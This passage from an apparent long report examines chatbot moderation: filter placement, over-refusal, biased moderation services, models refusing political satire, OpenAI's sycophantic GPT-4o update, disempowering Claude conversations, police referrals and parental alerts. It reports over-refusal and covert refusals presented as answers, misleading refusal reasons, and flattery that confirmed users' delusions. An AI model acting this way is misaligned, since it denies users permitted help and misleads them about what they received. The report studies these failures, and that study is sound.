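A filter can check the user's message, the chatbot's answer or both. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares these three options with a fourth, in which a second model rewrites flagged answers instead of blocking them. The researchers work at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, and their main test used Microsoft's own filter.

Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from harmless to severe. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one with no other filter running. People then labelled every prompt and answer for harm and scored whether the answer addressed the prompt. An outcome counted as useful if the user received a harmless, relevant answer. A refusal could count as relevant if it engaged with the request, for example by giving a reason and suggesting something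 safer.

| Design | Useful outcomes | Harmful answers shown | Conversations blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,175 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Check the message | 598 | 16 | 622 | 41 |
| Check the answer | 1,071 | 30 | 120 | 26 |
| Check both | 573 | 12 | 651 | 65 |
| Check the answer, rewrite if flagged | 1,188 | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Checking only the chatbot's answer kept far more conversations useful than checking the user's message. Hu and colleagues think this is because the chatbot's own training already handles most harmful requests safely, so the filter only has to catch the rest. A filter on the message blocks the request before the chatbot can handle it well.

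The gap is smaller for ordinary users than it appears in the first column. Only 41 of the 622 messages that the input filter blocked were harmless, so most of the lost "usefulness" was considerate answers to people who had asked for something harmful. Such answers have value, particularly for a person writing about self-harm, but losing one is different from leaving an innocent question unanswered. The designs are closer in the number of harmless prompts they blocked, at 41, 26 and 65.

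The answer filter was also less accurate than its good overall result suggests. It missed 30 of the 46 harmful answers. Of the 120 answers it flagged, only 16 were harmful, and human labellers had judged the other 104 harmless and relevant.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a provider set a limit on harmful answers, then choose the most useful design within it. In this test, a provider that could accept harmful answers in no more than 1% of conversations would have to check both the message and the answer, which would block half the conversations. At a limit of 2%, checking only the message would be the best of the three blocking designs, and above 2.4%, checking only the answer would be. There is no agreed limit, and users have no part in setting it.

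The researchers found the same ordering when they used 5,654 prompts from the public ToxicChat set, a different filter, answers from GPT-5 and language models as graders. The share of useful outcomes was 84.3% when the filter checked the message, 92.6% when it checked the answer and 83.2% when it checked both.

Real traffic is mostly harmless, so the differences there are much smaller. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real messages from two days of use. Checking both the user's message and the answer blocked about 224 conversations. Checking only the answer blocked about 172 and let through roughly two more harmful answers (120 against 118). In both cases, about four in five of the blocked conversations had begun with a harmless message, an example of the base-rate problem. These blocks were not necessarily mistakes, because a harmless question can still draw a harmful answer that deserves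 blocking. The labels came from an automatic grader, as privacy rules barred the researchers from reading the messages. Blocks of any kind affected only about one conversation in 700.

Placement also affects speed and what a filter can prevent. Chatbots usually display text as they write it, so a filter that waits for the finished answer has to hold the text back or withdraw it after the user has begun reading. One version of Qwen3Guard avoids the wait by checking each piece of the answer as the chatbot writes it. If the chatbot can send emails or make payments, a check on its final answer may come after the action. McCann's permission gate is meant to close this gap.

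### Over-refusal, rewriting and safe completions

Over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, comes from the trained chatbot itself as well as from filters. Researchers measure it in chatbots with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. XSTest established this approach in 2023. It pairs these prompts with similar unsafe ones, so a chatbot can't score well by answering everything. Newer tests apply the idea to health questions and to models that handle images.

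Developers have tried to address the problem by moving away from all-or-nothing refusals. Safe completions, a training method OpenAI researchers described in 2025, rewards the model for giving the harmless part of an answer and leaving out the dangerous detail. The reward depends on the answer, whereas older refusal training depended mostly on whether the request looked bad. A chemistry student who asks why two cleaning products are dangerous together could get an explanation and a safety warning without a recipe.

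Hu and colleagues' fourth design does the same job outside the chatbot, and its results give evidence on both benefits and risks. When the filter flags an answer, a small classifier decides whether the request should get a rewritten answer or a polite refusal, and a second classifier identifies the subject. A small language model writes the new version. The original filter checks it once, and the system blocks it if the filter flags it again.

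The rewriting stage recovered 117 of the 120 flagged answers, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. It didn't stop any of the 30 harmful answers that reached users, because the filter had never flagged them. Rewriting took about half a second on average, compared with nearly 14 seconds when full language models made the two routing decisions. Those times exclude generating the original answer and running the filter's checks, so a user would wait longer.

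Users received less than the headline result suggests. In a separate review of 109 examples, only 37 were substantive rewrites. The other 72 were refusals tailored to the request, which averaged 61 words and replaced answers that had averaged 326. Since most of the flagged answers in the main test were harmless, many people would get a short refusal instead of a good answer, and the study would count that refusal as useful.

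Some rewrites also removed crisis-line details from answers to people who may have been at risk of self-harm. Hu and colleagues couldn't say how often. A likely cause is the way they tuned the rewriting instructions. In the public version, passing the filter made up 60% of the score, relevance 30% and an independent check of harmlessness only 10%. Instructions tuned that way will tend to produce rewrites that avoid whatever words set off the filter, and a self-harm filter is likely to react to sentences about suicide, including the one with the helpline number.

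Rewriting also raises a problem of honesty, because a rewrite can look like an answer but in substance decline the request. In the public test, an AI judge found such covert refusals in 31 of the 146 rewrites from the chosen design. A simpler version that always rewrote and never openly refused produced 106 covert refusals out of 230, and it scored slightly higher on usefulness than the rest. A single AI judge is weak evidence, but the pattern matches the concern about partial compliance in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

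Safe completions carry the same risk unless the answer states that something is missing. Developers could test for this by asking people what they think they were told, which neither study did.

### Whose messages get blocked

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using four collections of hateful and harmless text. One of the services, OpenAI's, also filtered hate speech for ChatGPT. The table gives their results on 50,000 online comments that all annotators had labelled the same way.

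| Service | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google text moderation | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Amazon's service made the fewest errors overall. But if 1,000 comments in a million were hateful, the same rate as harm in the earlier example, it would flag 919 of them along with nearly 75,000 harmless ones. Real traffic may well be easier to judge than the test comments, many of which mention a minority group.

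The services did much worse on implicit hate, which uses stereotypes or insinuation without slurs. On a collection of mostly machine-written examples, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts, Microsoft 63.9% and Amazon 51.9%. Some of these misses came from the threshold. When Perspective compared a hateful text with a harmless one from the collection, it scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, but it scored most of the hateful texts below the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers more guidance on setting thresholds.

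To find out what caused the errors, they swapped only the identity term in sentences, replacing a word for a minority group with one for the majority. Most minority terms raised the score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms, and the word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, that increase would cause an acceptable sentence scoring 0.3 to be blocked. Terms for Latinx people had little effect or lowered the score. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

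The likely cause is the labelled data. In one of the four collections, annotators had marked 85% of the sentences containing these terms as hateful, and a classifier trained on such text will learn to treat the term itself as a sign of hate. Chehbouni and colleagues found the same association in Anthropic's feedback data. A gay teenager asking for advice about coming out could therefore face this bias in both the filter and the model's own refusals.

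Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses and sorted them by cause. Between 6% and 27% of the wrong flags, depending on the service, were neutral sentences that mentioned a group. Counter-speech, which quotes or answers abuse to oppose it, made up 6% to 9%. Dialect accounted for up to 7%. Earlier research had found that hate labels are more closely associated with markers of African-American English than with standard usage. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up as much as 10% of OpenAI's wrong flags and none of Google's or Perspective's.

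These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often the services block speakers of African-American English. Some of the labels were also doubtful. When the researchers read the errors, they decided that 13% of Perspective's "wrong" flags and 10% of OpenAI's had caught real hate. They were unsure about another 9% to 17%, depending on the service. The services have probably changed since 2024, but the audit is still useful because others can repeat its method without access to a company's code.

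Wrongful blocking often harms the people the policy was meant to protect. A filter that blocks a lesbian's post because it contains a word bigots use silences her, while the bigots' insinuations still get through. This is a failure of representation as much as accuracy. Members of the group could have told the labellers which uses were friendly, but a single set of labels per text can't record that a word is abuse from one speaker and affection from another.

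There is little evidence on how well safety filters work in languages other than English. Hartmann and colleagues tested only English, but note that earlier studies of languages such as Hindi and Arabic often found worse performance. Hu and colleagues also used English prompts. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 other languages, but with translated general-knowledge questions rather than content to classify. At its medium setting, the larger model answered 84.7% of them correctly in Spanish and 58.3% in Yoruba. A model is unlikely to moderate well in a language it understands badly, but this is still a guess that needs testing.

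OpenGuardrails translated five English-language test sets into Chinese, including BeaverTails and XSTest. Translation produces test data quickly, but the data can only check whether a filter recognises the abuse and the harmless phrases that English speakers thought of. It will miss slurs that exist only in the other language, so Yoruba speakers, for example, would need to write their own test sets.

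### Political criticism

Some refusals affect more than the user, because they affect what people can say about their rulers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested this in ten commercial models from six companies, including one model from Meta. The Board is a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, and its money comes from a trust that Meta pays into. The Board states that Meta had no role in the research.

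The researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place they picked four targets: an office such as the presidency, a named leader, an institution and the government as a whole. They made seven requests about each target. Two were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for material that justified violence or made light of it. They sent each request five times in March 2026, in English and from an address in Australia, and collected 13,524 answers.

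The researchers also switched off the cloud companies' safety filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves. Evasive answers, such as a limerick that praised its target, counted as refusals. Software classified the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

The models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board's statistical model, which allowed for differences between models, places and targets, put the odds of refusal about 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group. With only ten places in the study, the uncertainty is large, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.8 to 27. The average also hides sharp differences between models:

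| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the study's text. A separate breakdown on Taiwan gives different figures for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, apparently because some labels are swapped, so the numbers for those models are uncertain. The overall gap is the same whichever labels are right.

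The gap isn't inevitable, since two models wrote everything they were asked for. But equal treatment doesn't guarantee free expression, as GPT-5.2 treated both groups almost alike yet refused nearly a quarter of requests for ordinary satire and protest material about either group.

The reasons models gave for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most requests for a flyer against the Turkish president, once adding that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, which don't bind a user in Australia. Either explanation would give a protester in Brisbane a false idea of the rules.

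Factors other than law could also explain the difference between restrictive and permissive places. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of critical requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Models may be cautious about topics that are sensitive in the news, whatever the local law allows. Restrictive laws also made no difference to other kinds of request. For both groups, models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time and refused over 90% of violent requests.

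When models did give opinions, they were more likely to advise supporting the permissive governments and more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. Of the 232 answers advising against protest in the restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for the permissive ones. Concern for the user's safety is a sensible reason for this advice if the user is in Riyadh, but less so if the user is in Australia, and the models had not been told that the user was anywhere near the protest.

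The Board says it "cannot determine the cause". The pattern could come from biases in the training text, feedback training, deliberate restrictions, or several of these at once. The Board thinks the weaker differences may reflect associations in the text, while the more consistent ones may reflect later training. That is a reasonable guess, but a test of outputs can't confirm it.

Separate research makes the first explanation plausible in other languages. The Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) reports a *Nature* study that found American models can absorb government influence from non-English training data. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments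 had set out to influence chatbots. The Board asked its questions only in English, so the *Nature* result can't directly explain its figures.

The Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government requests, and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer and which country imposed it. A company can only tell users this honestly if it knows why its model refused. Outsiders can't find out, but the company could, by asking the same model the Board's questions before and after feedback training and checking when the gap appears.

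## Records of real use: user ratings and account moderation

Providers also know far more than outsiders about what happens when people use their chatbots. Users' ratings, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, show which answers pleased the people who chose to rate them. Conversation logs show what people asked and how the chatbot replied. Chats that software has flagged as possible rule breaches help show where the dangers are, but only the kinds of danger the software looks for.

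Almost nobody outside the provider can check these records. Researchers can study a social network by collecting public posts, but Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. An outside auditor has to ask users to donate their chats, which is slow and reaches only people willing to share them. A company can open its records voluntarily, but unless the law guarantees access, it can close them again. In 2023, Twitter ended academics' free access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Most public knowledge about real use of chatbots therefore comes from providers' accounts of their own products.

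### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to an updated version of its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

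OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's behaviour specification, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

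A made-up example shows how a new signal can reduce an old one's influence without changing its scores. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings scores them at 0.2 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply wins 0.92 to 0.63. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins 0.72 to 0.68, a narrow lead that training can amplify. OpenAI gave no figures for its real weights.

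The company's checks missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though the company's behaviour specification listed it as something to avoid. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for flattery, and several worried more about tone and style. Users in a small A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like the model. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

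The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's flattery because it relied on the same kind of user feedback as the training. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and it had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from its monitoring. Staff changed the model's hidden instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI hadn't warned them of the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

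OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some models early, and to give users a choice of personalities. Few providers have described a mistake in this much detail, and the account is good evidence that training on live ratings can undo other training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings alone, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model with each change removed in turn. Those tests would have separated the effect of the ratings from that of memory or fresher data.

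### How people rated troubling conversations with Claude

The GPT-4o episode lasted a few days. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to see whether ratings mislead in everyday use. Mrinank Sharma, who also led the 2023 study of sycophancy, wrote the paper, *Who's in Charge?*, with a colleague at Anthropic and two outside academics.

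The team looked for what it calls disempowerment, in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each of these outcomes. A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild potential for false beliefs, and confirming a delusion about a government plot as severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read machine-written summaries of groups of similar chats, not the chats themselves.

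Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The team estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was less common but appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, for instance someone in acute crisis.

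Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, but less than 1% of those on software, the largest category. In some chats, a user's suspicions of surveillance grew over dozens of exchanges as Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, people sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always return to say so.

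These rates depend on how well one model can grade another. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one step on everything except the severe cases. The small model also wrongly discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

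The ratings came from more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of all three kinds, received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were also above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, but well below average when they had acted against their own values and often regretted it. So ratings can reflect a harm that the user notices, but someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to give a thumbs-down.

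This agrees with the randomised experiments on flattery, though it can't establish cause. People choose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. In the same data, troubling conversations became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. That was soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

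The researchers also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so the reward model neither favoured such replies, as raw thumbs ratings might have done, nor reduced their frequency. Anthropic has published the rating instructions, so other providers could run the same analysis on their own logs.

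### OpenAI's figures on mental distress

OpenAI looked for distress more directly in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates how many users show signs of three problems and how much an update to GPT-5 improved the replies they get.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Drop in poor replies, live traffic | Drop in poor replies, clinicians' ratings |
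|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so even 0.15% of them is more than 1.2 million people. Some users appear in more than one row.

Small error rates can distort estimates of such rare events, just as they cause safety filters to raise so many false alarms. If OpenAI's first figure is right, 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. Software that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users would count about 1,060 people, roughly 50% more than the true number. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

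More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI by writing model answers, advising on its approach and rating replies for safety. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared over 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones, and the last column of the table gives the results. In 71% to 77% of cases, they agreed on whether a reply was acceptable. That is better than the poor agreement among the three psychiatrists in Jafari's study, but a yes-or-no verdict is easier to agree on than a five-point score.

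The last two columns can't be compared directly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations, while the live-traffic figures compare it with the GPT-5 of August 2025. In both columns, a "poor" reply is one that falls short of OpenAI's own written guides. Clinicians reviewed those guides, so the standard isn't arbitrary, but a better score doesn't show that more people rang a helpline or felt less alone.

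### What a company's own records leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI both published findings that reflect badly on their products, which is a reason to take the findings seriously. But even a completely honest company's records would have gaps. A chat log ends when the user closes the window, so it can't show whether a suicidal user survived the night. Because Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations, they couldn't follow users from week to week.

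There is also no comparison group, so we can't tell from a count of people in distress whether the chatbot made things worse, helped or had no effect. Providers are best placed to find out, because they already run randomised tests on live users. The GPT-4o test measured whether people liked the model. A provider could instead ask users a month later whether they were glad they had taken the chatbot's advice.

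The public also cannot compare providers. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users in a week, while Anthropic's one in 300 is a share of conversations and uses a different definition of vulnerability. Each company chose its own definitions, counted with its own software and decided what to publish, so a provider could keep worse findings private.

### Warnings, bans and referrals

Providers also use flagged chats to act against individual users. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, a human reviewer at OpenAI who sees an imminent threat to other people can report it to the police. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct users to help if they talk of hurting themselves.

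*OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 announcement that anyone who tries to get sexual material involving children out of ChatGPT will see a warning that points to specialist support and will lose access for 24 hours. OpenAI bans repeat offenders permanently. It also released a classifier for images of abuse. In early tests with partners, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images for review than before while finding the same number of abusive ones, which almost doubles the share of flags that are correct.

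According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, in the first half of 2026. In the same period, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests. Both kinds of request come from the authorities and exclude cases in which OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative.

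### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known case of a provider deciding not to contact the police began in June 2025, when OpenAI's software flagged an account for possible violence and reviewers banned it. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old who had held the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school.

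O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. The ban had closed one account without removing the danger.

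OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to Tumbler Ridge. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026 for failing to warn police.

The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. Suppose software flags 10,000 accounts for violent talk, and the owners of five are planning an attack. If reviewers spot four of the five and wrongly suspect 1% of the others, they would give the police 104 names, including 100 people who planned nothing. Looser criteria would catch the fifth attacker only by adding more innocent people to the list. That may well be worth doing when lives are at stake, but it depends on how police treat the innocent people.

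On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline. Without one, nobody can tell how much the looser criteria increased the number of referrals.

The company announced new limits on the same day. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including how attackers got their weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a blog's summary of the announcement, this applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the information is available elsewhere online. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that teenagers will lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests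 violent intent. The Polish technology site CHIP adds that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that dwells on hurting someone. The site also reports that OpenAI may temporarily block an account after several such endings, and that it plans to tell the parents if the user is a teenager.

Limits on detailed accounts of past attacks could deny a would-be attacker a model to copy. They will also block historians and journalists, even those who explain why they are asking, which is a clear loss of user control. OpenAI offered no evidence of how much violence the limits would prevent. Ending a conversation is also risky, since someone talking through violent thoughts may have nobody else to tell.

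### Alerts to parents

OpenAI can also warn parents. If a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent should get a message when OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk conversation about suicide, self-harm, violence or, since August 2026, eating disorders. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews children's media and technology, tested these warnings by posing as teenagers. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* is one of the few outside checks on how account monitoring works in practice.

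The testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent. They then played one of four characters in crisis and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, although OpenAI aims to send one within an hour.

Longer tests produced four alerts in total. Before OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT on 18 August, the testers sent 990 prompts from a 13-year-old's account over several weeks. Child psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 541 of them called for crisis support. The prompts triggered two alerts, the first three hours after the first serious disclosure and the second three days after it. After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from a second account and triggered two alerts, both within an hour. Later conversations on the same subjects triggered no more. In an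 earlier assessment, Common Sense Media found that alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late.

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying chats than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year and mentions suicide for the first time may not trigger an alert. The evidence for this is thin, since it rests on four alerts. OpenAI also replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, a requirement it added to its help page only after seeing the draft. Some test accounts had been linked for less time, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, parents who set up the feature in an emergency would have had no working alerts that evening and no way of knowing it.

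The testers also received requests for ratings. Well into a conversation with a character who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, ChatGPT displayed two replies with a prompt to choose the better one. An hour into another conversation, about disordered eating, it displayed a request for a star rating on the App Store. If OpenAI trains on users' choices between replies, some of its preference data comes from people who are in no state to judge.

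### Protection against privacy

Monitoring can protect people only if someone can read what users write. The case for reporting a user to the police is strongest when a reviewer has read a specific threat to other people. By then the company has already intruded on the user's privacy, and staying silent would protect the user at the possible expense of the people threatened. The case weakens as the criteria for reporting widen. A novelist, a soldier with intrusive memories and a teenager repeating song lyrics can all sound violent, and people who fear a visit from the police may stop confiding in anyone.

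Alerts to parents involve a similar conflict. One of Common Sense Media's characters, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, wrote that he would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. For a child like her, a prompt alert could be worse than a late one. Yet on one linked account, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. Teenagers who believe this may reveal things they would otherwise have kept private, and then find that a parent knows. Telling them at the start who might be informed, and letting them name a different trusted adult, would give them back some control with little loss of protection.

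OpenAI cites user privacy as a reason to be cautious about referrals, but it has also resisted a privacy regulator. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for OpenAI's policies and the Tumbler Ridge attacker's interactions with ChatGPT in February 2026, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and issued an order in September. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would let someone outside the company examine what its reviewers saw without publishing anyone's chats.

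OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after that. Another total would add little, because outsiders would need other figures to judge the policy: how many accounts reviewers read, how many referrals police found to be groundless, how often parental alerts fail, and how many people successfully appealed a ban.

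## Cases of changed behaviour: what users can and cannot control

Few users will ever have an account closed, but a provider's decisions about how its chatbot behaves affect every user, and the provider can change those decisions at any time. A user's options after a change depend on who controls the relevant setting.

### Who holds each setting

| Layer | Who holds it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
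| Provider rules | The provider | Trained behaviour, safety filters, which model answers |
| Deployer settings | The organisation that builds the product | Hidden instructions, permitted topics, the strictness of some filters |
| User instructions | The person typing | Task, tone, length, point of view |
| Memory and personality settings | The account holder, from the options on offer | What the chatbot stores about the user, and its manner |
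| Choice of model | The account holder, from the provider's list | Which model answers, unless the provider overrides the choice |
| Running an open model | Anyone with the equipment and skill | Almost everything except what training has already built in |

Users can give instructions, change memory settings and choose a model, but the provider and the deployer decide how much these choices can change. Some of these settings also have effects that few people would expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models given a profile of the user tend to agree too readily, so someone who turns memory off may get franker advice.

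An open model is one whose files anyone can download. A person who runs one at home writes all the instructions and decides whether to use a filter, and no company can withdraw the model. The effects of its training remain, though. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, refused some of the Oversight Board's requests with no filter running. A home user would probably get similar refusals unless they retrained the model, which takes much more skill than typing a request.

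### Whose instruction wins

The Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour specification, settles conflicts by giving each rule a level of authority. Root rules come first, and no message from OpenAI, a deployer or a user can override them. System rules come second, and OpenAI can adjust them but deployers and users can't. Deployers' instructions come next, followed by users' instructions. Guidelines come last, as defaults the model can drop when the context shows that the user wants something else. The order is close to the three tiers that Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2023.

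Users can change some defaults, such as the model's neutrality on contested political questions. A student who has to defend the monarchy in a debate, for example, can ask for a speech that argues only that case. But nobody can get the model to produce sexual content involving minors, even if a novelist explains that the plot calls for it or a deployer permits it in the hidden instructions.

When a deployer and a user disagree, the model usually follows the deployer. The mother asking about paracetamol, for example, can't override a pharmacy chain's instruction to leave doses to the pharmacist. But under Anthropic's specification for its Claude models, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, and should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the deployer's instructions. So the mother might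 not be told the dose, but she should learn that she needs to ring someone.

Both documents describe intended behaviour, which models don't always match. Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* reports that flattery persisted after the Model Spec had banned it.

### A setting the employer holds

Slack, the workplace messaging service, shows how a deployer's setting works in practice. Its content safety filters cover Slackbot (an AI assistant), search and a tool that builds automated workflows, and they have three levels:

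- Maximum adds a block on profiling named employees, for instance by performance or by protected characteristics such as race.
- Default blocks violent language, hate speech, sexual content, illegal activity and attempts to manipulate the model.
- None removes these filters but leaves Slack's other protections in place, along with the safety training of the underlying models.

Only workspace owners and administrators can change the filter level. Slack suggests they might do so to follow company policy or local regulation, or to stop the filter from blocking legitimate work such as searching for security information. An employee whose reasonable question triggers the filter has to ask an administrator for help.

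Individual users should not control this setting, because their choices could harm other people. If every user could choose None, a manager could switch off the protection that staff need and ask Slackbot to profile them. But the owners who control the setting are often the employer, who may also want the profiles. Slack's default level does not include the extra block on profiling, so employees get it only if someone in charge turns it on. They would have more protection if Slack made that block the default and told everyone in the workspace when an administrator removed it.

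### The removal of GPT-4o

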